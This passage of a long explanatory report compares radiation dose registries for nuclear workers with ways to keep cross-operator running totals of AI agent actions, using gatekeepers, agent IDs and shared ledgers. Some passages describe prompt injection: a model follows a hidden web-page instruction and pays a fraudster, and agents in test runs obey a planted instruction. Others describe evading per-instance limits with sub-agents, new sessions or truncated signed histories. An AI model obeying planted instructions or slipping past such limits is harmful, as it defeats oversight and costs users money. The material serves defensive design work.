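After these and other corrections, the Canadian risk estimate for solid cancers fell to 1.77 per sievert, compared with 2.80 in a 2004 study of the same workforce. The remaining increase came entirely from 3,088 people who started at AECL between 1956 and 1964. Their average recorded dose was 29 mSv. An earlier study that used AECL's own files found an average of 15 mSv, even though it included people who had worked there before 1956. This difference would be expected if the registry had lost many of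 the zero-dose workers. The pattern of cancers also did not fit a radiation effect well. Leukaemia, which usually has the strongest link to radiation, did not rise with dose in this group, while rectal cancer, which has no such link among atomic bomb survivors, contributed to the increase.

The evidence for a fault in the records is good but not conclusive. The dose files from the earlier study are lost, so nobody can compare the two sets person by person. Zablotska and colleagues concede that the early workers' risk may really have been different. Setting a group aside after seeing its result is also risky, because researchers scrutinize unwelcome findings more than convenient ones. The estimate of −1.20 for everyone else has a confidence interval wide enough to include both no effect and the risk found among atomic bomb survivors, so it doesn't show that radiation protected them.

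The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Verifying Canadian Nuclear Energy Worker Radiation Risk* (2011), a summary of the investigation, described the early workers' doses as very likely under-reported. Under-reporting doses is a different fault from losing people with zero doses, though either could inflate the risk estimate. Health Canada agreed not to share the data for further cancer research until someone had confirmed their quality.

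*Exposure to protracted low-dose ionizing radiation and incident dementia* (Frangione, Colman and colleagues, 2025) used the registry to study nuclear plant workers in Ontario, but excluded all 3,181 who had ever worked for AECL because of continuing concerns about their dose measurements.

### What later studies found

Later research with better data still finds a risk at low doses. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) covers about 308,000 workers in Britain, France and the United States. *Overview of epidemiological studies of nuclear workers* (Wakeford, 2021) gives the study's estimate of excess relative risk as 0.48 per gray for all cancers except leukaemia. Most of these workers' dose came from gamma rays, for which a gray is equivalent to a sievert. A 2023 update, summarised in Scimex's *Nuclear workers' health may be at risk from low-dose radiation*, estimated 0.52 per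 gray for solid cancers and found a higher risk per unit of dose among workers with the lowest total doses.

Much of the British data in INWORKS comes from the country's research registry. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues analysed that registry separately in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (2018). They followed 167,003 workers for an average of 32 years, and their estimate was 0.28 per sievert. All these estimates are far below the 6.65 that the 15-country study gave for Canada.

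Wakeford's main worry about INWORKS is that employers may have missed some dose in the early years. Only 6 percent of its workers accumulated more than 100 milligrays, but without them the estimated risk per unit of dose would be 0.81 instead of 0.48. If these workers' records are missing some early dose, the true risk could be lower than 0.48.

Canada has also produced a much larger study of power plant workers. *Protracted exposure to low-dose ionising radiation and cancer incidence* (Hinton, Rodriguez-Villamizar and colleagues, 2025) followed 75,350 people who had worked at five nuclear plants and found 4,370 cancers. The workers had more solid cancers overall than the general population, including more melanoma, colon cancer and prostate cancer, but less lung cancer.

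Hinton and colleagues present only weak evidence for their conclusion that low doses increased the risk of melanoma and prostate cancer. Melanoma became an estimated 32 percent more common per 100 mSv, and prostate cancer 12 percent, but neither trend was statistically significant. Lung cancer became less common as dose rose, probably because of differences in smoking or other habits that the study couldn't adjust for. Similar differences could have affected the other results.

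The dementia study by Frangione and colleagues has a similar problem. Among 60,874 workers, the risk of dementia rose with dose. But workers with less than 1 mSv had a 63 percent higher risk than those with none, while workers with 50 to 100 mSv had a 50 percent higher risk. A fraction of a millisievert seems unlikely to do that much harm. Workers with no recorded dose may have differed from the others in ways that affect dementia.

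### What registries have been shown to achieve

The best-supported benefit of dose registries is their use in research, since they hold decades of individual measurements. But as the National Research Council's *Occupational Radiation Studies* (2006) points out, employers collected these doses to show that they were following the rules, not to study disease. An employer's records can also be more complete than a central registry. In Canada, AECL's own staff list included thousands of people missing from the registry.

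There is also evidence that registries can identify people close to a limit. The clearest comes from at least 11 American transient workers whose 2024 totals of 20 mSv or more appeared only when the NRC combined their records, which was too late to keep anyone out of a job. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission says that the registry tracks doses to ensure that workers stay within the limits, but this describes the registry's purpose, not how many excess doses it has prevented. Measuring that would require counting the workers whom sites turned away or moved to other jobs because of a registry total.

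Contractors at Fukushima Daiichi used daily readings from TEPCO and their own ledgers to move workers who were approaching a dose limit. This suggests that running totals can change decisions when they arrive in time, but it doesn't show that a national registry with yearly reporting would have the same effect.

The claim that registries lower doses has the weakest support. Doses at nuclear sites have fallen a great deal since the early decades, when some weapons plants exposed workers to doses that would be unacceptable today. Registries grew over the same period, but so did the pressure to reduce doses in other ways. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* page attributes today's low averages to the ALARA rule. Many countries also lowered their dose limits.

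Some of the fall in recorded doses may not be real. If hospital staff wear their badges less often, the registry's average goes down while their exposure stays the same.

Employers who track running totals can also lower individual doses without reducing workers' combined dose. Japanese maintenance firms rotate people between branches across the country to even out their doses. If a job gives one fitter 20 mSv, splitting it between two might give each 10 mSv. That keeps both further from the limit, but under the linear no-threshold model the expected number of cancers is unchanged. To reduce that number, the plant would have to add shielding, shorten the job or find another way to do the work.

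## Deciding which AI system an action is recorded against

A radiation dose belongs to the person whose body received it, so nobody has to argue about whose total it counts towards, though lost badges and missing reports can make that total wrong. A worker who changes employer, surname or country still has the same body, so a registry only has to recognise them.

An AI system's action doesn't belong so obviously on one record. Suppose an AI system pays an invoice. The system runs on a model, a large file of numbers that a developer produced by training, and the developer may be running the same model for millions of people at once. A company may have added its own instructions and tools and sold the result to a customer, who started a session that morning. The session may then have started a helper, or "sub-agent", which made the payment. The payment could be recorded against the model, the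 company, the customer, the session or the sub-agent. By next week, the developer may have updated the model, and somebody may have copied the session and run it twice.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, gives the example of seventeen running copies of Anthropic's model Claude, which could be counted as one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but concedes that these are hard to isolate in practice and describes the identity of AI systems as unsolved. Record-keeping doesn't need a full answer, because a key only has to group actions that somebody has a reason to add up.

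### Five candidate keys

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, led three papers that supply much of the vocabulary. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a context window (the text a model is currently working from) together with the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them.

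An agent can persist when its computer and model change. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a personal assistant that moves from a laptop to a server, switches to another model and resumes an unfinished task, while its user still treats it as the same assistant. On this view, the agent consists of its identity, memory and code, and the model is a replaceable part.

| Key | What it refers to | What a total under it is good for |
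|---|---|---|
| Model version | one fixed release of a model | finding a fault that every copy shares |
| Instance | one session with its own history | noticing that a session has gone wrong, and stopping it |
| Agent | a lasting assistant, through many sessions | following a task that builds up slowly |
| Operator | the organisation that runs the system | judging how well that organisation controls its systems |
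| User | the person or firm the system acts for | noticing one project spread over several services |

An operator's total is like a nuclear plant's dose file, which can be complete for that plant but include nothing from anywhere else. The user's total is closest to a worker's running total, because the same person or company moves between operators.

### Twelve actions, counted five ways

Suppose a rule allows at most 8 recorded actions a day under one key, where a recorded action is a payment to somebody the user has never paid before. Operators A and B run the same version of the same model, each with its own gatekeeper. Operator A's system makes 4 such payments for user X and 3 for user Y. Operator B's system makes 5 for X. Each user has one session with each operator, and each session belongs to a separate agent.

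| Key | Totals | Over the limit of 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | 4, 3 and 5 | no |
| Agent | 4, 3 and 5 | no |
| Operator | A has 7, B has 5 | no |
| User | X has 9, Y has 3 | X, by 1 |
| Model version | 12 | yes, by 4 |

If each operator counts only its own actions, no limit is triggered. If A's payments came first, B's gatekeeper approved X's ninth payment because B had counted it as the fifth. To stop that payment, B would have needed A's count of X's payments and a way to tell that both accounts belonged to X.

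X's 9 payments are over the limit, and somebody should ask X about them, because they might come from a busy week with new suppliers or from a thief using X's accounts. The model's total of 12 is also over the limit but means very little by itself, because a limit chosen for one customer is far too low for a popular model, which could pass it within a second. A limit on a model would have to be a rate, such as recorded actions per million sessions.

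But the model's total can also reveal a pattern that the users' totals can't. Suppose twelve users each made one payment, and all twelve payments went to the same fraudster because the model had followed the same hidden instruction on a web page. No user's total would be above 1, so only someone looking at the model's actions across both operators would see the pattern.

It therefore makes sense to store every available key with each action and choose later which totals to calculate. The NRC can add up American doses by licensee or by worker because each record identifies both. Finance has a precedent for the user's total. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying details about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. The brokers correspond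 to A and B, and the trader to X.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes one allowance shared across many AI agents, workflows and customers, with a single running total. The system would refuse an otherwise acceptable action if it would make the total exceed the allowance. The total adds up estimated losses instead of counting actions, since agents take many different kinds of action. Such a budget could have stopped X's ninth payment, but only if A and B had both used the same one.

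### Whether a fresh instance should start at zero

There is a reasonable case for starting each new session's record at zero. A new session normally has no memory of the last one, and Chan and colleagues treat separate instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as a user's bank account. If an attacker hijacked yesterday's session, the damage may have ended with it. Blocking today's session for what yesterday's did would then be like counting one worker's dose toward another's limit.

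The trouble is that a new session costs almost nothing. With a limit of 8 per instance, a user who opens a new chat after every eighth action never exceeds it. Sub-agents have the same effect without any help from the user. If an agent starts *k* sub-agents, and each has its own limit *L*, the group can take

$$(k+1)\,L$$

actions. Ten sub-agents and a limit of 8 would allow 88.

A better answer is to start the instance's total at zero while the user's total carries on. A total for all related instances would also help, but it requires knowing which instances came from which. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest how a deployer, their word for an organisation that runs AI systems for users, could track these relationships.

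| What happens | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| The user opens a new chat | new instance ID |
| The user reloads a saved session | keep the old ID, or link a new one to it |
| The user regenerates an answer and continues both versions | a separate ID for each branch, linked to their common ancestor |
| The user combines several instances into one system | new ID, linked to each part |
| The user fine-tunes the model (trains it further) | new system ID, linked to the original |

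They intended these links mainly for investigating incidents, but the links would also prevent a counting error. Suppose an instance has taken 6 recorded actions when its user splits it into two branches, and each branch then takes 2 more. The correct total is 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. If both branches inherit the 6, each has a total of 8, and adding them gives 16. If both start at zero, adding them gives only 4. A record-keeper who follows the links back to the ancestor can count each action once.

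Users can break the links by copying an old conversation by hand into a new chat, which the deployer's software will treat as unrelated. Chan and colleagues mention that a deployer could compare a user's sessions for similarities, but they consider this check invasive and suitable only where the stakes are high. A deployer also can't see a system that a user builds at home from two deployers' models.

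### What a version change does to the record

Suppose a model takes 7 recorded actions on Monday. The developer releases an update overnight, and the new version takes 5 on Tuesday. If the limit is 8 over two days, neither version reaches it, although the model's total across both versions is 12.

Restarting the total after an update makes sense if the update fixed the fault that caused the actions, but not if it changed only the tone of the model's answers. If any update could clear the record, developers would also have a reason to release one just for that purpose. A registry can avoid having to choose by keeping one total for each version and another for the whole series. Chan and colleagues allow for something similar with incidents, which an ID could list for one dated version of GPT-4 or for all of its versions.

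An accurate version label also helps. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the system and its safety tests.

An update shouldn't change the user's total. Whether a persistent agent keeps its total depends on what counts as the same agent. If its memory and unfinished work carry over to a new model, *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* would support keeping the record. Copying is harder because the old total applies equally well to two processes with the same memory, and assigning it to only one would let the other start from zero.

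### Proposals for naming the agent

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed an ID made up of an identifier for an AI instance and attached information about it. The identifier would combine a code for the system with one for the particular instance. The attached information might include the system card, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of ancestors and descendants.

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user's agent starts several sub-agents, possibly through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. No single AI company would have seen the whole operation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police could perhaps trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so in this case the IDs might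 only save time.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains why agents need a new ID in addition to the login credentials they already use. Many services use OAuth tokens, which let software into a particular service on somebody's behalf. A shop's token can't link an agent's purchases there to what the same agent did at a bank, or link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. Internet addresses don't reliably identify an agent either, because they change and several people may share one. The paper leaves open whether there should be a registry of agent IDs.

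Guidance on agents has since begun to treat traceable identity as a basic principle. An organisation should be able to establish which agent took any given action, on whose behalf and with what permission. Each agent needs a unique identifier, and credentials that expire, cover only stated tasks and can't be transferred to another agent. This is awkward for sub-agents that exist for only a few seconds, so their credentials need to be equally short-lived.

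*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a "broken attribution chain" when agents work across organisations. Each organisation logs its own agents, but nobody can connect one organisation's logs to another's. If the organisations have agreed on common rules, a shared identity system can link each agent to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and the other organisations can check who that principal is.

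On the open internet, there may be no authority that can issue such identities. A commercial platform can name its own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no equivalent issuer. An agent that behaves badly can come back under a new name. Its running total would then restart, as a worker's dose total would if workers could choose a new identity number whenever they approached the limit.

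*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally answerable for it. The paper proposes an independent registry that would tie each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Records would then stay linked to the operator or user, however often the model changed.

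### What is in use today

Several tools for identifying AI agents are in use. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives companies a directory for managing their own agents, and Google Cloud can give each agent a separate identity. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can check that they came from that product, but the signature doesn't identify the user or session.

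Payment systems come closer to providing a total across operators. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and that the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each tell that an agent made the purchase. The issuer could in principle add up all agent purchases on one card, whichever company ran the agents. That total would still leave out purchases on the customer's other cards and everything an agent does besides spending money.

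Registration has grown quickly in blockchain-based markets, where anyone can register an agent without a central operator's permission. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that these markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. This figure counts identities rather than separate agents or owners. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording their reputations in such markets, lists Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, as a security risk.

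On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. If each agent were limited to 8 actions, an average owner could take about 700 through their agents without any agent exceeding the limit.

Better signatures wouldn't solve this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes impersonating a registered agent, which cryptography can prevent, from registering many new, genuine agents, which only the cost of registration discourages. Someone who wants 800 actions under a limit of 8 per agent needs 100 identities. At $1 each, that is a $100 fee, which is no obstacle if the actions are worth more. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that tests of whether someone is a unique human, such as biometric checks, don't work for software that anyone can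 copy almost for free. It found no current standard that guarantees agents are distinct entities.

### Directories of agents and histories of actions

A directory that is excellent for finding an agent can still be useless for adding up what the agent did. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares how five systems handle discovering agents, checking identities and learning what the agents can do. The table lists these systems after the dose registry.

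| Record | What an entry holds | History of actions? |
|---|---|---|
| National dose registry | a worker's identity and each reported dose | yes, for doses |
| MCP Registry | the description and version of a server that offers tools to agents | no |
| A2A Agent Card | an agent's description of its skills, address and login methods | no |
| AGNTCY directory | skills, technical requirements and proof of who published the entry | no |
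| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | a company's agents and the rules for their access | not described |
| NANDA AgentFacts | signed claims about an agent | no, though developers are working on reputation scores |
| AgentHub (prototype) | abilities, supporting evidence and current status | changes of status only |
| ERC-8004 | registration and reputation | reputation only |
| EU database | a high-risk system, its provider and its purpose | no |

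*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a log of when an agent becomes active, deprecated or revoked. The log resembles a dose history in that software can add to it but not rewrite it, but it doesn't record the actions an agent takes between those changes.

The EU's database, part of its AI Act of 2024, covers systems such as those that screen job applicants. The Act provides for companies to register each high-risk system they supply, with contact details, the intended purpose, a short description of how it works and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities that use such systems have to register too. Some entries, including those for law enforcement, go into a section that the public can't see. Logs of what a system does stay with the organisations that supply or use it, so the database can't show how often a system has acted, or for whom.

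Reputation systems usually record the past as other parties' opinions. A score of 4.8 out of 5 doesn't show whether an agent made eight payments or eight thousand, and nobody can add the scores from two markets to get a total. Reid and colleagues want these systems to resist Sybil attacks and to correct for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when they combine reviews. They found no deployed system that does both.

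The database of incidents that Chan and colleagues propose would be closer to a dose history, but it would still omit ordinary actions. X's 9 payments might not look like an incident until somebody added them up.

### Cost, surveillance and borrowed IDs

Every operator and service would have to handle IDs, which is a lot of work if most agents only do low-risk tasks such as comparing hotel prices. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments, focused on large financial transactions, contact with people and other actions that directly affect the world. Services could still admit agents without IDs but limit how fast they make requests. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates for websites.

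The privacy objection is harder to meet, because linking a user's actions makes the user's total both useful and intrusive. An ID can work like a tracking cookie, and the times and details of an agent's actions may reveal who its user is even if the ID doesn't. Companies could leak the link between IDs and users, and governments could demand it. Across the three papers, Chan and colleagues propose collecting less where the risk is low, showing each party only what it needs, and letting a trusted intermediary hold the user's identity until somebody has good grounds to ask for it. The intermediary could make a total for X possible by giving both operators the same code for X and keeping the name to itself, though this would also make it a very attractive target.

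People can also remove an ID. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues accept that users can strip identifying data from a file and may be able to remove watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content. Their best answer is for services to ask for the ID before acting on a request. Someone who has removed the ID then loses access or gets slower service, much as a contractor without a passbook may have to wait at the gate.

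Lending is harder to prevent. If Y lets X use Y's ID, X can make 5 more payments without taking Y's total over 8, and X's own record stays the same. Chan and colleagues expect some users to refuse to lend their IDs, since a borrower could permanently damage an ID's reputation. They admit that this won't stop someone from using their own ID to buy goods for another person, which they compare to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. A stolen ID could also put a thief's actions on an innocent user's record. Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

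## Keeping one record of AI actions across operators and platforms

An ID can show whose agent took an action, but somebody still has to collect the records, add them up and stop any action that would push the total over the limit. Operators A and B each had a gatekeeper that counted correctly, but together they let user X make nine payments when the limit was eight. Neither gatekeeper had the other's count, just as a nuclear plant that admits a visiting worker without a dose history has no record of the worker's earlier doses.

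### What a gatekeeper checks

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, describes a gatekeeper as an AI system that works to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Some designs use ordinary software instead.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a demanding version, called a verifier. It relies on a "world model", which predicts what an action will do, and a "safety specification", which defines the acceptable effects. The verifier approves the AI's output only if it can give a quantitative guarantee that the predicted effects meet the specification. For an agent that pays invoices, the world model might cover who receives the money and whether the bank can recall it, and the specification might forbid large payments to unknown accounts.

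*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a later, simpler design. The AI model proposes an action from a fixed list of types. A rule-based checker, with no language model in it, allows or denies the proposal, and trusted software carries out the allowed actions. A cleverly worded web page might mislead the model, but it can't change how the checker applies its rules. Those rules cover who is asking, what the session covers, how the data are labelled and what the tool can do.

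Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no finite set of rules lets a gatekeeper recognise every safe program. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must therefore turn away some safe ones. For example, if a safe program must eventually answer every customer, the gatekeeper has to work out whether a program that hasn't answered yet ever will.

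Even a flawless gatekeeper would have trouble enforcing limits on totals. Its specification could limit X to eight payments a day across all operators, but the gatekeeper could apply that rule only if it had data on what X's agents were doing elsewhere.

A single gatekeeper for everyone would have this information, but is unlikely. In 2024, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, considered timely international agreement less likely (*Safeguarded AI*), and the programme had turned to making society more resilient instead. Different operators will probably keep running different gatekeepers, and some will have none.

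### Correct approvals that add up to too much

One gatekeeper can keep a total under control if every action passes through it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves this for a gatekeeper that starts with a budget B₀ and gives each action a charge c for the risk it adds. The gatekeeper allows an action only if the charge fits within what remains of the budget, then subtracts it. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes a safe one or asks a person. Charges are never negative and the balance can't fall below zero, so the charges for all the actions it allows satisfy

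$$\sum_t c_t \le B_0$$

If n operators each run such a gatekeeper with a separate budget of B₀, every gatekeeper satisfies this inequality, but the combined total can reach nB₀. Five gatekeepers with a budget of 100 each could allow a total of 500 without any of them exceeding its budget. Similarly, a contractor kept to 6 mSv at each of four sites received 24 mSv in total.

*The Irreversibility Budget* tested the effect in a simulation of a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would accept $250,000 of exposure (the loss left after refunds and cancellations) over a trading day. Then a supplier's price alert gave every agent a good reason to buy at once. Every order passed the separate checks, but the company's exposure exceeded its limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit.

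The excess grew with the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the limit, but 200 reached 9.7 times the limit and 1,000 reached 48 times. When a shared ledger checked every order against one running total, no run exceeded the limit. The simulated agents all belonged to one company and placed their orders through one trusted system, so applying the result to rival operators is an inference, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on who owns the gatekeepers.

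Guarantees weaken in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues give the case of a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. An AI system that provably meets its specification under that model will meet it in reality, over n steps, with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε at 0.001, an operator whose system takes 200 steps can promise at least 82 percent. If five operators' systems each take 200 steps for the same user, the operators can promise only 37 percent for all 1,000 steps. No operator would calculate the lower figure unless it knew about the other four.

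People can also divide harmful work among AI systems so that each part looks harmless on its own. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines a related problem, in which agent skills that are acceptable individually break a safety policy when combined. A running total would help only where the harm grows with the amount of one kind of action.

### Who keeps the records now

The fullest record of an agent's actions is usually the log of the company that runs it. Chan and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that this company can generally see everything the agent produces, while a tool provider, such as a flight-booking site, can see only what concerns its own service. The company could also store everything the agent receives, but might decide against it to protect users' privacy. If someone runs an agent on a home computer, there may be no company log.

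The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. The system's supplier and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Suppliers must also report serious incidents, such as a death or major damage to property, to a national authority. They normally have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, and less in the most serious cases.

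| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging, for listed high-risk uses such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Reporting serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026 and set the two logging dates. It did not postpone the article on incident reports, but that article will probably have little effect before December 2027 because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were postponed. Systems on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply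 by 2 August 2030 regardless.

An assistant that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the logging duty wouldn't cover it. If it did, A's log would contain four of X's payments and B's log would contain the other five. Incident reports wouldn't provide a full record either, because they resemble the notice a licensee sends after an excess dose, not a dose history. Nobody would have to report X's nine payments unless they had caused serious harm.

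The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. B could learn from such an exchange about a trick that had fooled A's model, but it wouldn't get a count of X's payments.

Leaving AI logs with each operator is much like leaving dose records with each employer. Every file can be accurate and still omit what happened before the user arrived. The AI logs may also be deleted sooner. Canadian licensees must keep dose records for five years, so a new employer can still ask for them, but an operator that kept its logs only for the European minimum would have nothing left from seven months ago.

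### Three designs modelled on radiation practice

Operators could share a running total of an AI agent's actions through a central register, through a signed history that the agent carries, or by exchanging records directly. These designs are inferences from how radiation workers' doses are tracked, except for the parts credited below to published work.

| | Central register | Signed history | Direct exchange |
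|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation model | national dose registry | radiation passbook | letter or call to another employer |
| What operators send | a code for the user, the type and size of the action, the time | a signed entry with the same details, added to the agent's file | the user's total with that operator |
| When | before each action that counts | after each action; the agent shows the file before the next | when another operator asks |
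| Who can query | gatekeepers, for a yes or no; users, for their own file; investigators with good grounds | anyone to whom the agent shows the file | operators that have an agreement |
| Main failure | operators that don't join; outages | copies and missing pages | operators that don't know of each other |

A central register would work best if it held as little data as possible. It could count payments without storing conversation text or supplier names. Prompt updates matter more than such details. A daily file would be enough for investigators, but a gatekeeper deciding whether to stop a payment needs a total that includes earlier payments from the same day. The delay is much longer in American dose records, where a radiographer's dose can take 16 months to reach the national database.

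The closest published proposal, from Blycha and colleagues, is an independent registry that would tie each AI system to a legally responsible person and attach machine-readable legal terms to the system. Software would check these terms each time the system acted, and revoking them would end its authority to act. The registry mainly covers who is responsible and what an agent may do. Adding a running total, as in *The Irreversibility Budget*, would be a further step.

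**A signed history** needs no central database. After each action, the operator adds an entry with a cryptographic signature, which shows who wrote it and reveals any later change. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so nobody can remove one from the middle unnoticed.

Missing entries at the end are harder to detect. If X's agent has used 80 units and then uses 15 more at operator A, it can show operator B a copy saved before the last entry. Every signature on that copy is genuine, but the total is 80 instead of 95. There is only one copy of a paper passbook, which makes this difficult, but software can send the same file to five instances in a moment. B could ask a central service for the number of the latest entry, but then the operators would still need a central service. A signed history is therefore probably the weakest of the three designs for AI.

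The nearest published idea is certification, which Chan and colleagues discuss in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A certificate supports a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has, and the issuer can revoke it. Certificates suit facts that rarely change, but a running total changes with every action, so a certificate for it would soon be out of date.

**Direct exchange** is the easiest to start. If A and B already work together, B can ask A for X's count before approving a large payment. Reid and colleagues call such an arrangement federated governance, in which several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules, but none can control the others' agents. They contrast it with a company that governs all its own agents and with the open internet, which has no central authority. Direct exchange suits federated governance but would be of little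 use on the open internet, because B could not know whom to ask.

It also becomes unwieldy as operators join, because if every pair needs its own link, five operators need 10 links and 50 need 1,225. A reply can go missing too, as in the Texas case, where a radiographer exceeded the annual limit while the previous employer's report was mislaid. A few firms with a common customer can manage these problems, but a register makes more sense for a whole market.

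### Five approvals at the same moment

None of the designs is safe yet, because instances of an AI agent can act for the same user through five operators within the same second. A radiation worker can be in only one place at a time. While a fitter is inside a plant, no other site is adding to the fitter's dose, so a total that was right at the gate stays right until the fitter leaves. Even the doctor with two hospital jobs built up her excess dose over weeks, so either hospital had time to notice.

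Suppose a user has an allowance of 100 units a month and has used 80. Five instances each propose an action that costs 15 units, and five gatekeepers query the central register at the same moment. The register gives each the correct answer, that 20 units are left. Since 15 is less than 20, all five approve, and the total becomes

$$80 + 5 \times 15 = 155$$

Every record was accurate and up to date, and every gatekeeper applied the rule correctly. But each answer was no longer true once another gatekeeper acted on the same 20 units.

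The worst case depends on how many gatekeepers check at once. With a limit L, a remaining allowance r and n gatekeepers that each approve as much as they can, the total reaches

$$(L - r) + n r = L + (n-1)\,r$$

In this example that is 180. The risk is greatest at the start of the month, when the user's record shows all 100 units unused, because it would then be 500.

Agents often respond to the same thing, so their simultaneous actions may have a common cause. *The Irreversibility Budget* includes an analysis of public test runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84 percent of the agents exposed to a given instruction took the same outward action.

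Quicker reporting helps but does not solve the problem. The purchasing simulation also included a circuit breaker, which halted all the agents once their observed losses reached the limit. Because it could react only to losses that had already happened, losses ended 3 percent over the limit even with instant information. When the information arrived 50 time steps late, a delay equal to the length of the buying burst, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, almost as bad as with no shared control.

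### Reserving the allowance before acting

Hotels deal with a similar problem when they put a hold on a guest's card at check-in. The bank sets the money aside before the guest spends it, so another shop can't count on the same funds. A register of AI actions could do this with the user's allowance. *The Irreversibility Budget* describes the steps for agents within one trusted system:

1. The gatekeeper asks to reserve the cost of the proposed action.
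2. The ledger adds that cost to everything already used or reserved. If the sum is within the limit, it records the reservation, and otherwise it refuses.
3. The agent acts, and the gatekeeper confirms the reservation. If the action doesn't happen, the gatekeeper cancels it and the units become available again.

The ledger must check each request and record its reservation in one indivisible operation. If it checked all five requests before recording any reservations, the total could still reach 155.

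| Request | Left before | Asked for | Answer | Left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 15 | reserved | 5 |
| Second to fifth | 5 | 15 each | refused | 5 |

The total stops at 95. This is again an inference, but the method has several drawbacks when applied across rival operators. Every action that counts toward the total has to wait for the ledger. In a test on one machine, without permanent storage, reserving and confirming took 2.6 millionths of a second, but a message to another company's computer and back would take thousands of times longer. The delay hardly matters for a bank transfer, but it might for an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a minute.

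If the ledger breaks down, operators must either stop work or carry on without its protection. Reservations also need to expire, because an agent that crashes after reserving 15 units would otherwise keep them from everyone else. An attacker could also block the user's legitimate work by reserving the whole allowance and never using it.

The simulation gives some idea of how much useful work the limit would block. With the shared budget set at the company's limit, all the routine orders before the price alert went through, but only 14 percent of the orders in the rush did. The rush used up the budget, so even routine orders then had to wait for the next period. Letting an authority approve a limited number of exceptions restored 93 percent of the orders after the rush, but added $75,000 of exposure, which someone had knowingly accepted.

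### Dividing the allowance in advance

Operators can avoid the queries by splitting the allowance beforehand. If the five gatekeepers divide the remaining 20 units equally, each has 4, so all five refuse the 15-unit action and the total stays at 80. The total can't go above 100, however many instances act at once. The NRC's advice that two employers split a worker's dose limit relies on the same arithmetic.

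The drawback is that this method wastes capacity, since it refused all five actions when there was room for one. A user who does nearly everything through one operator would be worst off. With an equal split at the start of the month, that operator would stop the user at 20 units while 80 went unused at the others. Unequal shares help if somebody can predict where the user will need them. The operators also have to know how many of them there are, because a sixth that joins mid-month has no share until the others give up part of theirs.

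A mixture would suit many cases. Each gatekeeper could draw a small block of units from the register, use it without further queries, then request another. With blocks of 2 units, a gatekeeper would contact the register once for every two one-unit actions, and each operator would hold at most 2 unused units. Large, rare actions could still be reserved separately. *The Irreversibility Budget* suggests something close to the block method for delegating work, giving an agent tokens that it must spend, not merely show. Preventing tokens from being spent twice would again require a trusted record of those already used.

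### No agreed unit of harm

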